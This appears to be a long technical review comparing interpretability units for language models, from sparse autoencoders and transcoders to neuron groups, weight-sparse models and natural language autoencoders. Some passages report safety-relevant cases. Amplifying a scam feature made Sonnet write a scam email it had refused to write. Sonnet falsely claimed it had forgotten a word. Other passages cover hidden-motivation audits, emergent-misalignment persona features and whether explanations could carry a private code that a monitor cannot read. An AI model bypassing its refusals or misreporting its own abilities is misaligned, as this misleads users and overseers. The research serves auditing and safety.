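People who favor dictionary features want interpretable units mainly so that they can use them. Someone auditing a model for deception has to find where the model represents it, monitor that representation, and see what happens when they strengthen or weaken it. If deception has its own feature, all three tasks involve a single direction in the model's activation space.

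Templeton and colleagues usually needed one prompt or a few to find a feature. They ran text about the concept through the model, listed the most active features, and read their automatically generated descriptions. Using this and other methods, they found features for biding one's time, treacherous turns, sycophantic praise, scam emails and biological weapons.

Monitoring for a concept means reading the feature's activation on every token, and the evidence for this use is thinner. Templeton and colleagues measured how often the concept is present when the feature is active. They had more difficulty measuring how often the feature is active when the concept is present, which matters more for a monitor that must not miss anything. The Arabic feature in the small model, for example, was inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active, so a monitor using only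 one of the two would have missed some Arabic tokens.

To change a concept's strength, researchers fix the feature's activation at a chosen value v:

new x = x + (v − f)d

To set a feature to a chosen value, researchers shift the residual-stream vector along the feature's output direction, in proportion to the difference between that value and the feature's actual activation. The rest of the vector stays the same, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. By default, Sonnet refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money. When the researchers set the scam-email feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet wrote one.

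In another experiment, researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, which was false because a transformer cannot do this. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

Researchers can also find a direction without a dictionary, and with less computation, by averaging the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. Templeton and colleagues tried this on seven concepts for which changing the dictionary feature had worked. It worked about as well for two and failed for five. They used a handful of example texts for each concept, though, and say that with more examples the simpler method may do as well or better.

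They put more weight on a dictionary's ability to reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, such as the internal conflict in the forgetting experiment. A list of neurons can do this too, as Transluce's "bible" neurons show. Features add one meaning per unit. Suppressing a polysemantic neuron to remove one concept also disturbs the others that share it, and removing a concept spread over 27 neurons requires changing many of them at once.

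In 2024, the usefulness of dictionary features for safety was still mostly a hope. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had found features that were plausibly useful for safety but had not shown that any of them were.

### Feature descriptions in recent safety work

Some auditors now give feature descriptions to AI agents. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, gives one agent a tool for reading features at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The tool runs the model on 50 prompts and collects the 50 most active features on each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards the features marked as low-level or syntactic, along with any token whose remaining features don't form a coherent set. A filter like this depends on each description having one clear subject.

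*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes reusing features across models. Auditors would describe each new model using features from a fixed panel of reference models, and separately report whatever the panel does not cover.

A clearer test of usefulness comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow task begins to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined OpenAI's GPT-4o with an SAE trained on the base model. Of the SAE's features, number 10 was the most effective at pushing the original model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, it was most active on those that tried to give the assistant a different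 character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature based on these texts and on what the model wrote when the feature was artificially activated.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open-weight models. They compared feature activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation had grown stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity had weakened. Changing individual features produced misaligned behaviour at rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their baseline rates.

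The return to baseline is the better evidence that these features matter to the effects of fine-tuning. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its observed range to get an interesting effect, and a model pushed that far may misbehave in ways it never would on its own. This concern applies less to reversing a misalignment that fine-tuning has already caused.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the ones most closely tied to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This step relies heavily on each unit having one meaning, because the same search for a polysemantic neuron would probably return several unrelated kinds of document. The other steps (comparing activations, changing them and measuring the result) would also work on neurons. The experiment therefore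 shows that features are good enough for this job, but not whether a well-described group of neurons could do it too.

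## The case for transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains at one point in a model. To trace a circuit, a researcher also has to know how the model computes one feature from another, and much of that computation happens in the MLP layers. Supporters of transcoders accept the argument from superposition but train the dictionary to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

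### Why links between SAE features change with the text

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the vectors entering an MLP layer and another on the vectors leaving it, and wants to know how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second. Call the later feature's activation f′ and its input direction e′. The layer's neurons lie between the two features, with activations a₁ to aₙ and output vectors v₁ to vₙ. When the later feature is active, then apart from a constant,

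f′ = a₁(e′·v₁) + a₂(e′·v₂) + … + aₙ(e′·vₙ)

Now raise the earlier feature by one unit, which adds its output direction d to the layer's input. If the model has simple ReLU neurons, each with one input vector w, a neuron that is on changes by w·d and a neuron that is off doesn't change. So

change in f′ = the sum of (w·d)(e′·v) over the neurons that are on

The rest of the text determines which neurons are on. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the earlier feature raises the input to each by one unit. The first neuron raises the later feature and the second lowers it by the same amount. The link is then 1 when only the first neuron is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when both are. The earlier feature can therefore raise, lower or have no effect on the later one, depending on the text. Gated neurons make the link even more variable, because their response to a change in the input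 varies continuously.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that SAE features typically combine a very large number of a layer's thousands of neurons. They imagine a feature for Polish surnames on the input side of a layer. An experiment on one text may show that it helps to activate some feature on the output side. But English surnames might do the same on another text, and on others the Polish feature might be active while the later one is not. Averaging over many texts gives a general answer but doesn't show how much the link matters on any one of them.

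### One input direction and one output direction

A transcoder replaces the whole tangle of neurons with features that each have a single input direction e and a single output direction d. When the vector z enters the layer, feature i has the activation

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·z + cᵢ)

where cᵢ is a constant, and it adds fᵢdᵢ to the predicted output. Now take feature j of a transcoder in a later layer. When it is active, its activation is eⱼ·z′ + cⱼ, where z′ is the residual stream at that layer. Because z′ is a running sum of what the earlier blocks wrote, it contains the term fᵢdᵢ, and the share of feature j's activation that comes directly from feature i is

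contribution of i to j = fᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the text. The second depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If dᵢ·eⱼ is 0.5, feature i adds 2 to feature j's input when its activation is 4, and nothing when it is inactive. (Models also rescale the vector before each block, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as multiplication by a constant.)

Features at different tokens interact through attention. If an attention head gives weight A to the earlier token and applies its fixed matrix M to what it reads there, then

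contribution of i to j through the head = fᵢ × A × (eⱼ·Mdᵢ)

Again the weights supply a fixed part, but A varies with the text, and the method takes it as given without explaining it.

Fixed links also let a researcher learn something about a feature without running the model on any text. Multiplying the feature's input direction by the model's token vectors shows which tokens would activate it directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames.

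### The first tests, in 2024

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters) and two of EleutherAI's open Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion). Each transcoder had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so 24,576 for GPT-2 small. They also trained SAEs on the outputs of the same MLP layers, then put each reconstruction back into the model and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. At a given L0, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, and they grant that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

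They rated the interpretability of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each feature was. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. That difference is too small to favour either kind, but it suggests that fixed links do not make features harder to interpret. Among the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

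They then tried to work out what a feature responds to from its circuit alone, without reading any of the text that activates it. For feature 355 in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, they started from a place where it was strongly active, listed the earlier features that contributed most, and repeated the step for the strongest of those. Links at the same token led back to first-layer features for semicolons, and links through attention led to features for years, surnames and opening parentheses at the preceding tokens. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and when they looked at the text they found passages such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

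Other attempts went less well. The circuits of a second feature suggested that it responded to phrases like "with a total estimated". This description fit many of its strongest examples, but at lower activations the feature often responded to something else. A third feature responds to "caught", mainly as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLP layers, the two values were 16.45 and 9.00. A researcher who read only the transcoder circuit would therefore underestimate how sharply the model distinguishes the two uses.

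### Higher scores, and a skip connection

The strongest claim for transcoders as units to describe comes from EleutherAI. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both kinds of dictionary on the MLP layers of four small models. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from the layer's input straight to its output:

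MLP output ≈ W₂ TopK(W₁z + b₁) + Sz + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest feature activations, and S is a matrix learned jointly with the other parameters. Without S, a small change in the input can change the output of a transcoder with 32 active features only along those features' 32 output directions, whereas an MLP's output can change along many more. S approximates the missing change linearly, so the features can be used for the nonlinear part.

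Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and also scored them, on about 500 features per dictionary. These are the results with 32 active features, where the last two columns give the rise in the model's loss when the dictionary's output replaces the layer's:

| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss rise, SAE | Loss rise, skip transcoder |
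|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did best in every comparison. Its descriptions also stayed accurate at lower activations than the SAE's did. On Pythia-160M, the only model used to test a transcoder without the skip path, that version scored nearly as well on descriptions (85.4% on fuzzing) but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE. So the transcoder accounts for the gain in readability and the skip path for the gain in accuracy. But the skip path is a dense matrix with no features to describe, and its interpretation was left to later work, so the list of described units omits part of what improved the reconstruction.

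The 2025 scores may also partly reflect where a feature reads from, because the SAEs read the MLP's output while a transcoder's features read its input. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem in their blind rating by using an SAE trained on the layer's input, and they found almost no difference between SAE and transcoder features. Their sample was small and their test was different, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, the 2025 scores alone can't show that the transcoder's objective makes its features easier to describe.

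Simple classifiers recognised properties of a text about equally well using features from either kind of dictionary. The two kinds were also equally prone to feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with L might be inactive on "lion" because there is a separate "lion" feature.

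### Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

If every MLP layer has its own transcoder, the same concept can appear again and again. On a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, Anthropic's researchers found a path of seven links made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, collapsed such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If D(m→l) is the matrix of output directions that features in layer m use for layer l, and f(m) is the list of their activations, then

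output of MLP l ≈ D(1→l)f(1) + D(2→l)f(2) + … + D(l→l)f(l)

The training loss is the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder reduced the whole chain to features in the first layer.

Replacing all the MLP layers with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for a small 18-layer model, with 10 million features, and ran it on prompts where the original model predicted the right next token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of these prompts. The reconstructions had an average L0 of 88 and an error of about 11.5%. A version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

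A model that matches the original half the time is a poor substitute for it because errors in one layer feed into the next. To study a particular prompt, the researchers use a local replacement model, which adds back each layer's reconstruction error and holds the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. On that prompt, the local model's outputs exactly match the original's, and the links between its features are linear. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also distinguishes full from local replacement models. The added errors appear in the circuit as nodes with no inputs and no meaning. For an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were errors, and the researchers could not trace the origin of Haiku's refusal.

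Ameisen and colleagues also compared their dictionaries with the 18-layer model's own neurons. Because a neuron's higher activations are easier to interpret, they set every activation below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. Cross-layer transcoders beat single-layer ones on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability, and both did substantially better than neurons at any threshold. For the circuits, they chose a threshold at which neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries. In their example circuits, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones, and the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37 respectively.

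This was the strongest evidence against neurons when it appeared, but the neurons had not been trained to make up for what the threshold removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that adding one small trained linear map let a short list of neurons match the original model's predictions better than transcoders do, though the neurons' reconstruction error was still higher. Ameisen and colleagues themselves say that single-layer transcoders, or even neurons, can replace cross-layer transcoders and still give useful results.

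Researchers have since used the simpler single-layer kind on larger open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the largest such study so far, traced circuits in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an", the article that "accountant" needs. The circuit contains features for "accountant" that activate features for saying "a" or "an". Setting the accountant-type features to zero made "an" less likely. Changing them while holding all the other features fixed had a much weaker effect, which fits a circuit where they act through the article features. A list of feature descriptions without the links between features would not have predicted that intermediate step.

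### A test on a model with known units

In ordinary models nobody knows the true units, so a dictionary with good scores may still have found the wrong ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on a token. The layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of 8 known vectors. Its neurons are also easy to describe. Using their descriptions, a language model could tell texts that activate a neuron from texts that don't 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss.

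They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, so that either could in principle recover the true vectors. The transcoder's error was 0.010 and the SAE's was 0.038. For every true output vector, they found the closest output direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

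This is surprising because the SAE has the easier task, since its input already contains the outputs it must rebuild. Korznikov and colleagues think that the SAE has too much freedom. Many sets of directions can rebuild the outputs well, and the SAE can learn a convenient set that the model doesn't use. A transcoder must also get the conditions for activating each direction right, which rules out many of those sets.

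The transcoder had the same form as the layer it was imitating, an advantage it would lack on an ordinary MLP. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the test with 4 and 16 active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, and the transcoder did better each time. It still wasn't accurate. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the transcoder recovered the neurons' input directions less well, averaging 0.564. The model was tiny and its sparse structure suits dictionaries, so there is little reason to expect a closer match in a large one.

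### The same outputs by a different computation

A transcoder can be readable and reproduce a layer's output accurately on its training data without computing it the way the layer does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that researchers, himself included, underappreciated this when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only has to give a readable account of what a vector contains, whereas a transcoder stands in for a computation, and if it uses a different method from the layer, it may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

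His example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, throughout the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and produces the whole answer at once. The layer treats this input like any other, but the shortcut uses one active feature instead of three, so the sparsity penalty favours it. This happened even when the repeated input made up only 5% of the data.

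Olah notes that a transcoder can't diverge too far from the model's computation, because it has to match the model's state after every layer. He also tried penalizing any mismatch between how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. This removed the false feature in the toy example, though he doubts that a perfect match is the right target when the layer's neurons are in superposition.

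Circuits found with cross-layer transcoders can more easily differ from the model's actual computation, because a feature can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, demonstrates this in a toy model that computes a logical function. Suppose one layer computes whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the next checks that both are true. A cross-layer transcoder can recognise the right combinations of a, b, c and d in the first layer and write the final answer from there, so the second step is missing from the circuit. The sparsity penalty favours this because it depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors. Writing equally strongly to two layers instead of one makes that length only 1.41 times as great, while a second active feature would add a full penalty of its own. The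 paper also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

Ameisen and colleagues had seen a similar case. In the single-layer circuit for the Copenhagen prompt, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, which the cross-layer version does not show. They also made the same changes to features in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They therefore treat a traced circuit as a hypothesis and test it by strengthening or suppressing its features in the original model.

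## The case for other units

Neurons often respond to more than one concept, and a sparse dictionary can reproduce a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. Writing several descriptions for each neuron would ease the first problem without changing the units. Some researchers instead use neither an existing model's individual neurons nor dictionary features. They build features from groups of real neurons, train models whose neurons are easier to interpret, or describe a whole activation vector in words without dividing it into units.

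### Groups of neurons

If superposition spreads each concept over several neurons, the natural unit may be the group. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones. For a, the list of a layer's neuron activations on one token, the approximation is

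a ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + yₖzₖ

Each z is a feature, a list of weights over the layer's neurons that stays the same for every token. Each y is the strength of that feature on this token and can't be negative. The weights in z can be, since neurons have negative activations too. The method has five steps:

1. Run text through the model and record every neuron's activation in one MLP layer on each token.
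2. Fill the z's and y's with random numbers.
3. Hold the y's fixed and solve for the z's that give the smallest squared error. In each z, keep the largest 1% of the weights, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero.
4. Hold the z's fixed and multiply each y by a factor that reduces the error and is never negative.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the result settles, which took about 3,300 rounds on average in Llama-3.1-8B.

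In Llama, this leaves about 143 neurons per feature. A feature's direction in the residual stream is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This method limits how many neurons belong to a feature, whereas an SAE limits how many features are active on a token. It also fits the feature strengths to each token, whereas an SAE computes them in a single pass. In the two-neuron example, the French baseball text has activations of 0.5 and 0.87. With the three rows of that table as features, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 reproduce these activations exactly, whereas the three-feature dictionary returned values only half as large.

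Shafran and colleagues extracted 100 to 400 features per layer from 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 concepts. GPT-4o-mini then described each feature from the tokens on which it was strongest, and wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The SAEs from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, which were trained on far more text, did about as well. SAEs with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences did worse, but they were a weak baseline because training on so little data was unstable.

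The steering results favour neuron groups more clearly. The researchers amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini gave the text one score from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the described concept and another for fluency. Neuron groups beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. They often matched or beat the supervised baseline, the same difference of averages that Templeton and colleagues had tried, but their combined scores in Llama were only 0.10 to 0.45 out of 2.

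The groups also overlap in an orderly way. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day has some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the next-token scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised the score of that day's name and lowered nearly all the others. A larger SAE often splits one feature of a smaller SAE into several narrower ones, and Shafran and colleagues think this may reflect how the model combines neurons and not just be a by-product of training. If they are right, a core neuron could have a sensible description by itself, while a neuron that separates Sunday from Saturday would make sense only as part of its group.

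This method doesn't require retraining the model, so in principle it could cover all of Llama's MLP layers, but so far it has come nowhere near that. Even with 400 features in each of the 32 layers, it would have only 12,800 features, learned from 200 sentences, compared with 917,504 sign-split neurons. Shafran and colleagues write that scaling to thousands of features per layer will take more engineering. Detection and steering also don't measure how much of a layer's activity the features miss.

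### Models trained to have readable neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried changing the model itself. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually lowered the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few numbers in the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept widely.

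Under the constraint, the coordinates of the residual stream are also no longer arbitrary, because most changes of coordinates would turn zero weights into nonzero ones. Gao and colleagues therefore treat each coordinate, which they call a residual channel, as a possible part of a circuit, alongside neurons and the channels inside attention heads.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tested models trained with most of their weights set to zero. It used 20 tasks that each offer two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task it searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that still did the task well when every other part was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many links as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

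The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and 9 links. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value on double marks and a negative value on single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The neurons and attention channels in the circuit have 41 links in total, so the researchers hope that someone could work out such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. An exhaustive description of a model would depend on being able to do this, since it has to start from the units rather than from a known task.

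A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal. The unpruned model did wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket. This is good evidence for their account, because they derived the prediction from the circuit and tested it on the unpruned model. But tracing this circuit from its parts alone would be hard, because the parts have well over a thousand other links.

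In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds outside researchers to work with the company's staff, replicated the work on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than ordinary ones, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on a third, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the pruning had produced circuits the full model doesn't use:

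- The researcher invented a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.
- In the full model, one attention head focuses on the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends to every token equally.
- One unit is active on men's names in the full model and on women's names in the pruned one.
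- In sentences like "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged her", the pronoun should match the first name. The pruning examples always used a man and a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many pruned circuits did so and failed completely when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average.

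These results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether training with sparse weights makes neurons easier to understand. The replication also set deleted parts to zero, which produces smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, and the researcher suspects that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues call their own test an imperfect measure of faithfulness. The criticism weakens the sixteenfold figure, which depends entirely on pruning, more than the bracket circuit, whose prediction held in the full model.

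Sparser models also predict text less well than models of the same total size with more nonzero weights. A larger total size improves both capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and some of their units are still polysemantic.

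To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model next to it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the quotation-mark signal in a four-layer sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change into an ordinary model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose dictionary is the sparse model's residual channels, so this approach reintroduces the approximation that using neurons avoids. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to fully explain a frontier model this way, and instead propose bridged models for narrow, important kinds of text, such as text involving deception.

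### Descriptions without a list

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, put English text in the place of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a residual-stream vector in the place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one the vector came from. It reads the passages and predicts the vector. Training minimises

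loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original vector, scaled to length one, and ĥ is the prediction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't learn that way, because the error can't pass back through a choice of words, so reinforcement learning rewards it for text that leads to a small error.

Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first, so the researchers start by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text excerpts. Explained variance is 0.3 to 0.4 after this step, and the main training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style.

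The loss does not require the text to be true or readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. They also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and carrots to cheese in the explanation, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

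Auditing gives a more direct comparison with dictionaries. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation, which an AI agent had to find without seeing the training data. Agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools, including SAEs. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motivation behind them. Neither the SAE nor the autoencoder was trained on the documents that had taught the model this motivation, but the autoencoder's two halves began as copies of the altered model and could draw on what that model had learned.

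The explanations also contain many errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. For a text giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three other names. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true of the model's internal state, which can't be checked against the source text. The explanations were still informative. Another model that read only an explanation picked the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, errors and reconstruction accuracy both increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues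 had found a roughly constant error rate in the Claude versions.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the criterion itself, because a sentence can contain enough information to single out a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction on one released autoencoder. Its reconstructor ranked a vector's own explanation above that of a vector from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the explanation above a copy with one claim falsified in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. The test assumes the original explanation is true, which is generous given the error rates that Lek and colleagues found.

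Training on more than reconstruction helps somewhat. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) supplied the verbalizer with vectors from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, then added a short final training phase that rewarded claims the text confirmed. The explanations became substantially more accurate, but using that reward throughout training made them vague. Longer training also made them worse at revealing some useful facts, such as the period when a book was written, even while reconstruction kept improving.

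Without a list of units such as neurons or dictionary features, a researcher can't trace a phrase in an explanation to a particular part of the vector. There are also no links to follow from one layer to the next, so the explanations can suggest a circuit but can't supply one. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it may add inferences that the vector doesn't contain, which a simple linear encoder is much less able to do. But the verbalizer may also be able to read information that the model stores in a form no single direction captures.

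An autoencoder's most important limitation for an exhaustive description is that it describes a model's state at one token of one text, and the supply of texts is endless. A model has a finite number of neurons, so a researcher can eventually describe them all. Each of the autoencoder's explanations runs to about 500 tokens, so covering all 32 layers of a model like Llama-3.1-8B would take 16,000 tokens of explanation for every token of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider even a single transcript impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Their method already works on frontier models, which has not yet been shown for neuron groups or sparse training, but its explanations of particular moments can't add up to a description of the whole model.

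## How much a label can say about a neuron with several meanings

Feldhus and Kopf (2025) surveyed the field in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and found that most methods give each neuron a single description. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a single description either leaves some of them out or covers far too much.

### One narrow label, one broad label, three labels

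Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 100 of 10,000 texts. It is strongly active on 50 of the 60 texts that contain legal phrases, 30 of the 40 that contain code and 20 of the 25 that are in Portuguese.

A label's precision is the share of matching texts that activate the neuron. Its recall is the share of activating texts that match the label.

| Label | Texts that match | Neuron active on | Precision | Recall |
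|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal phrases" | 60 | 50 | 83% | 50% |
| "Specialised or foreign-language text" | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 100% |
| "Legal phrases", "code" and "Portuguese" as three labels | 125 | 100 | 80% | 100% |

The narrow label leaves out half of what the neuron does. The broad label covers all of it, but predictions of the neuron's activity based on that label would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Three labels do well on both measures, and more exact wording could remove some of the remaining errors.

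The usual scoring method would hide most of this difference. Choi and colleagues used a mix of 20 strong excerpts and 5 random ones. On that mix, the broad label would fit all the strong excerpts and, on average, one of the random ones, so its precision would be about 95% instead of 5%. The narrow label would still miss half of the strong excerpts. An explainer that writes many candidate labels and keeps the one with the highest score will therefore tend to choose a broad one.

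*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) measured part of this effect in simulations of an idealised neuron that responds to exactly one concept. Labels that missed some of the concept lowered recall by 0.5 and left precision unchanged, while labels that covered too much did the reverse. For a neuron active on one input in a thousand, labels that missed some of the concept lowered the correlation score by 0.39 on a mix of top-activating and random inputs, but by 0.15 on an ordinary sample. Plain accuracy fell by 0.0005, so it is useless for judging labels of neurons that are nearly always inactive.

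### One label for each sign

Splitting a gated neuron by sign is the cheapest way to give it more than one label. With g = w₁·z and u = w₂·z as before, the activation a is close to g × u when the gate is well open. A small change δ in the input z changes g by w₁·δ and u by w₂·δ, so

change in a ≈ (u w₁ + g w₂)·δ

The vector in brackets is the direction in which the activation rises fastest. If u and g are positive and about equal, it points along w₁ + w₂. If u is negative and about as large as g in magnitude, it points along w₂ − w₁, so the activation becomes more negative along w₁ − w₂. The direction for negative activations is w₁ − w₂ rather than w₂ − w₁ because the gate has to be open in both cases.

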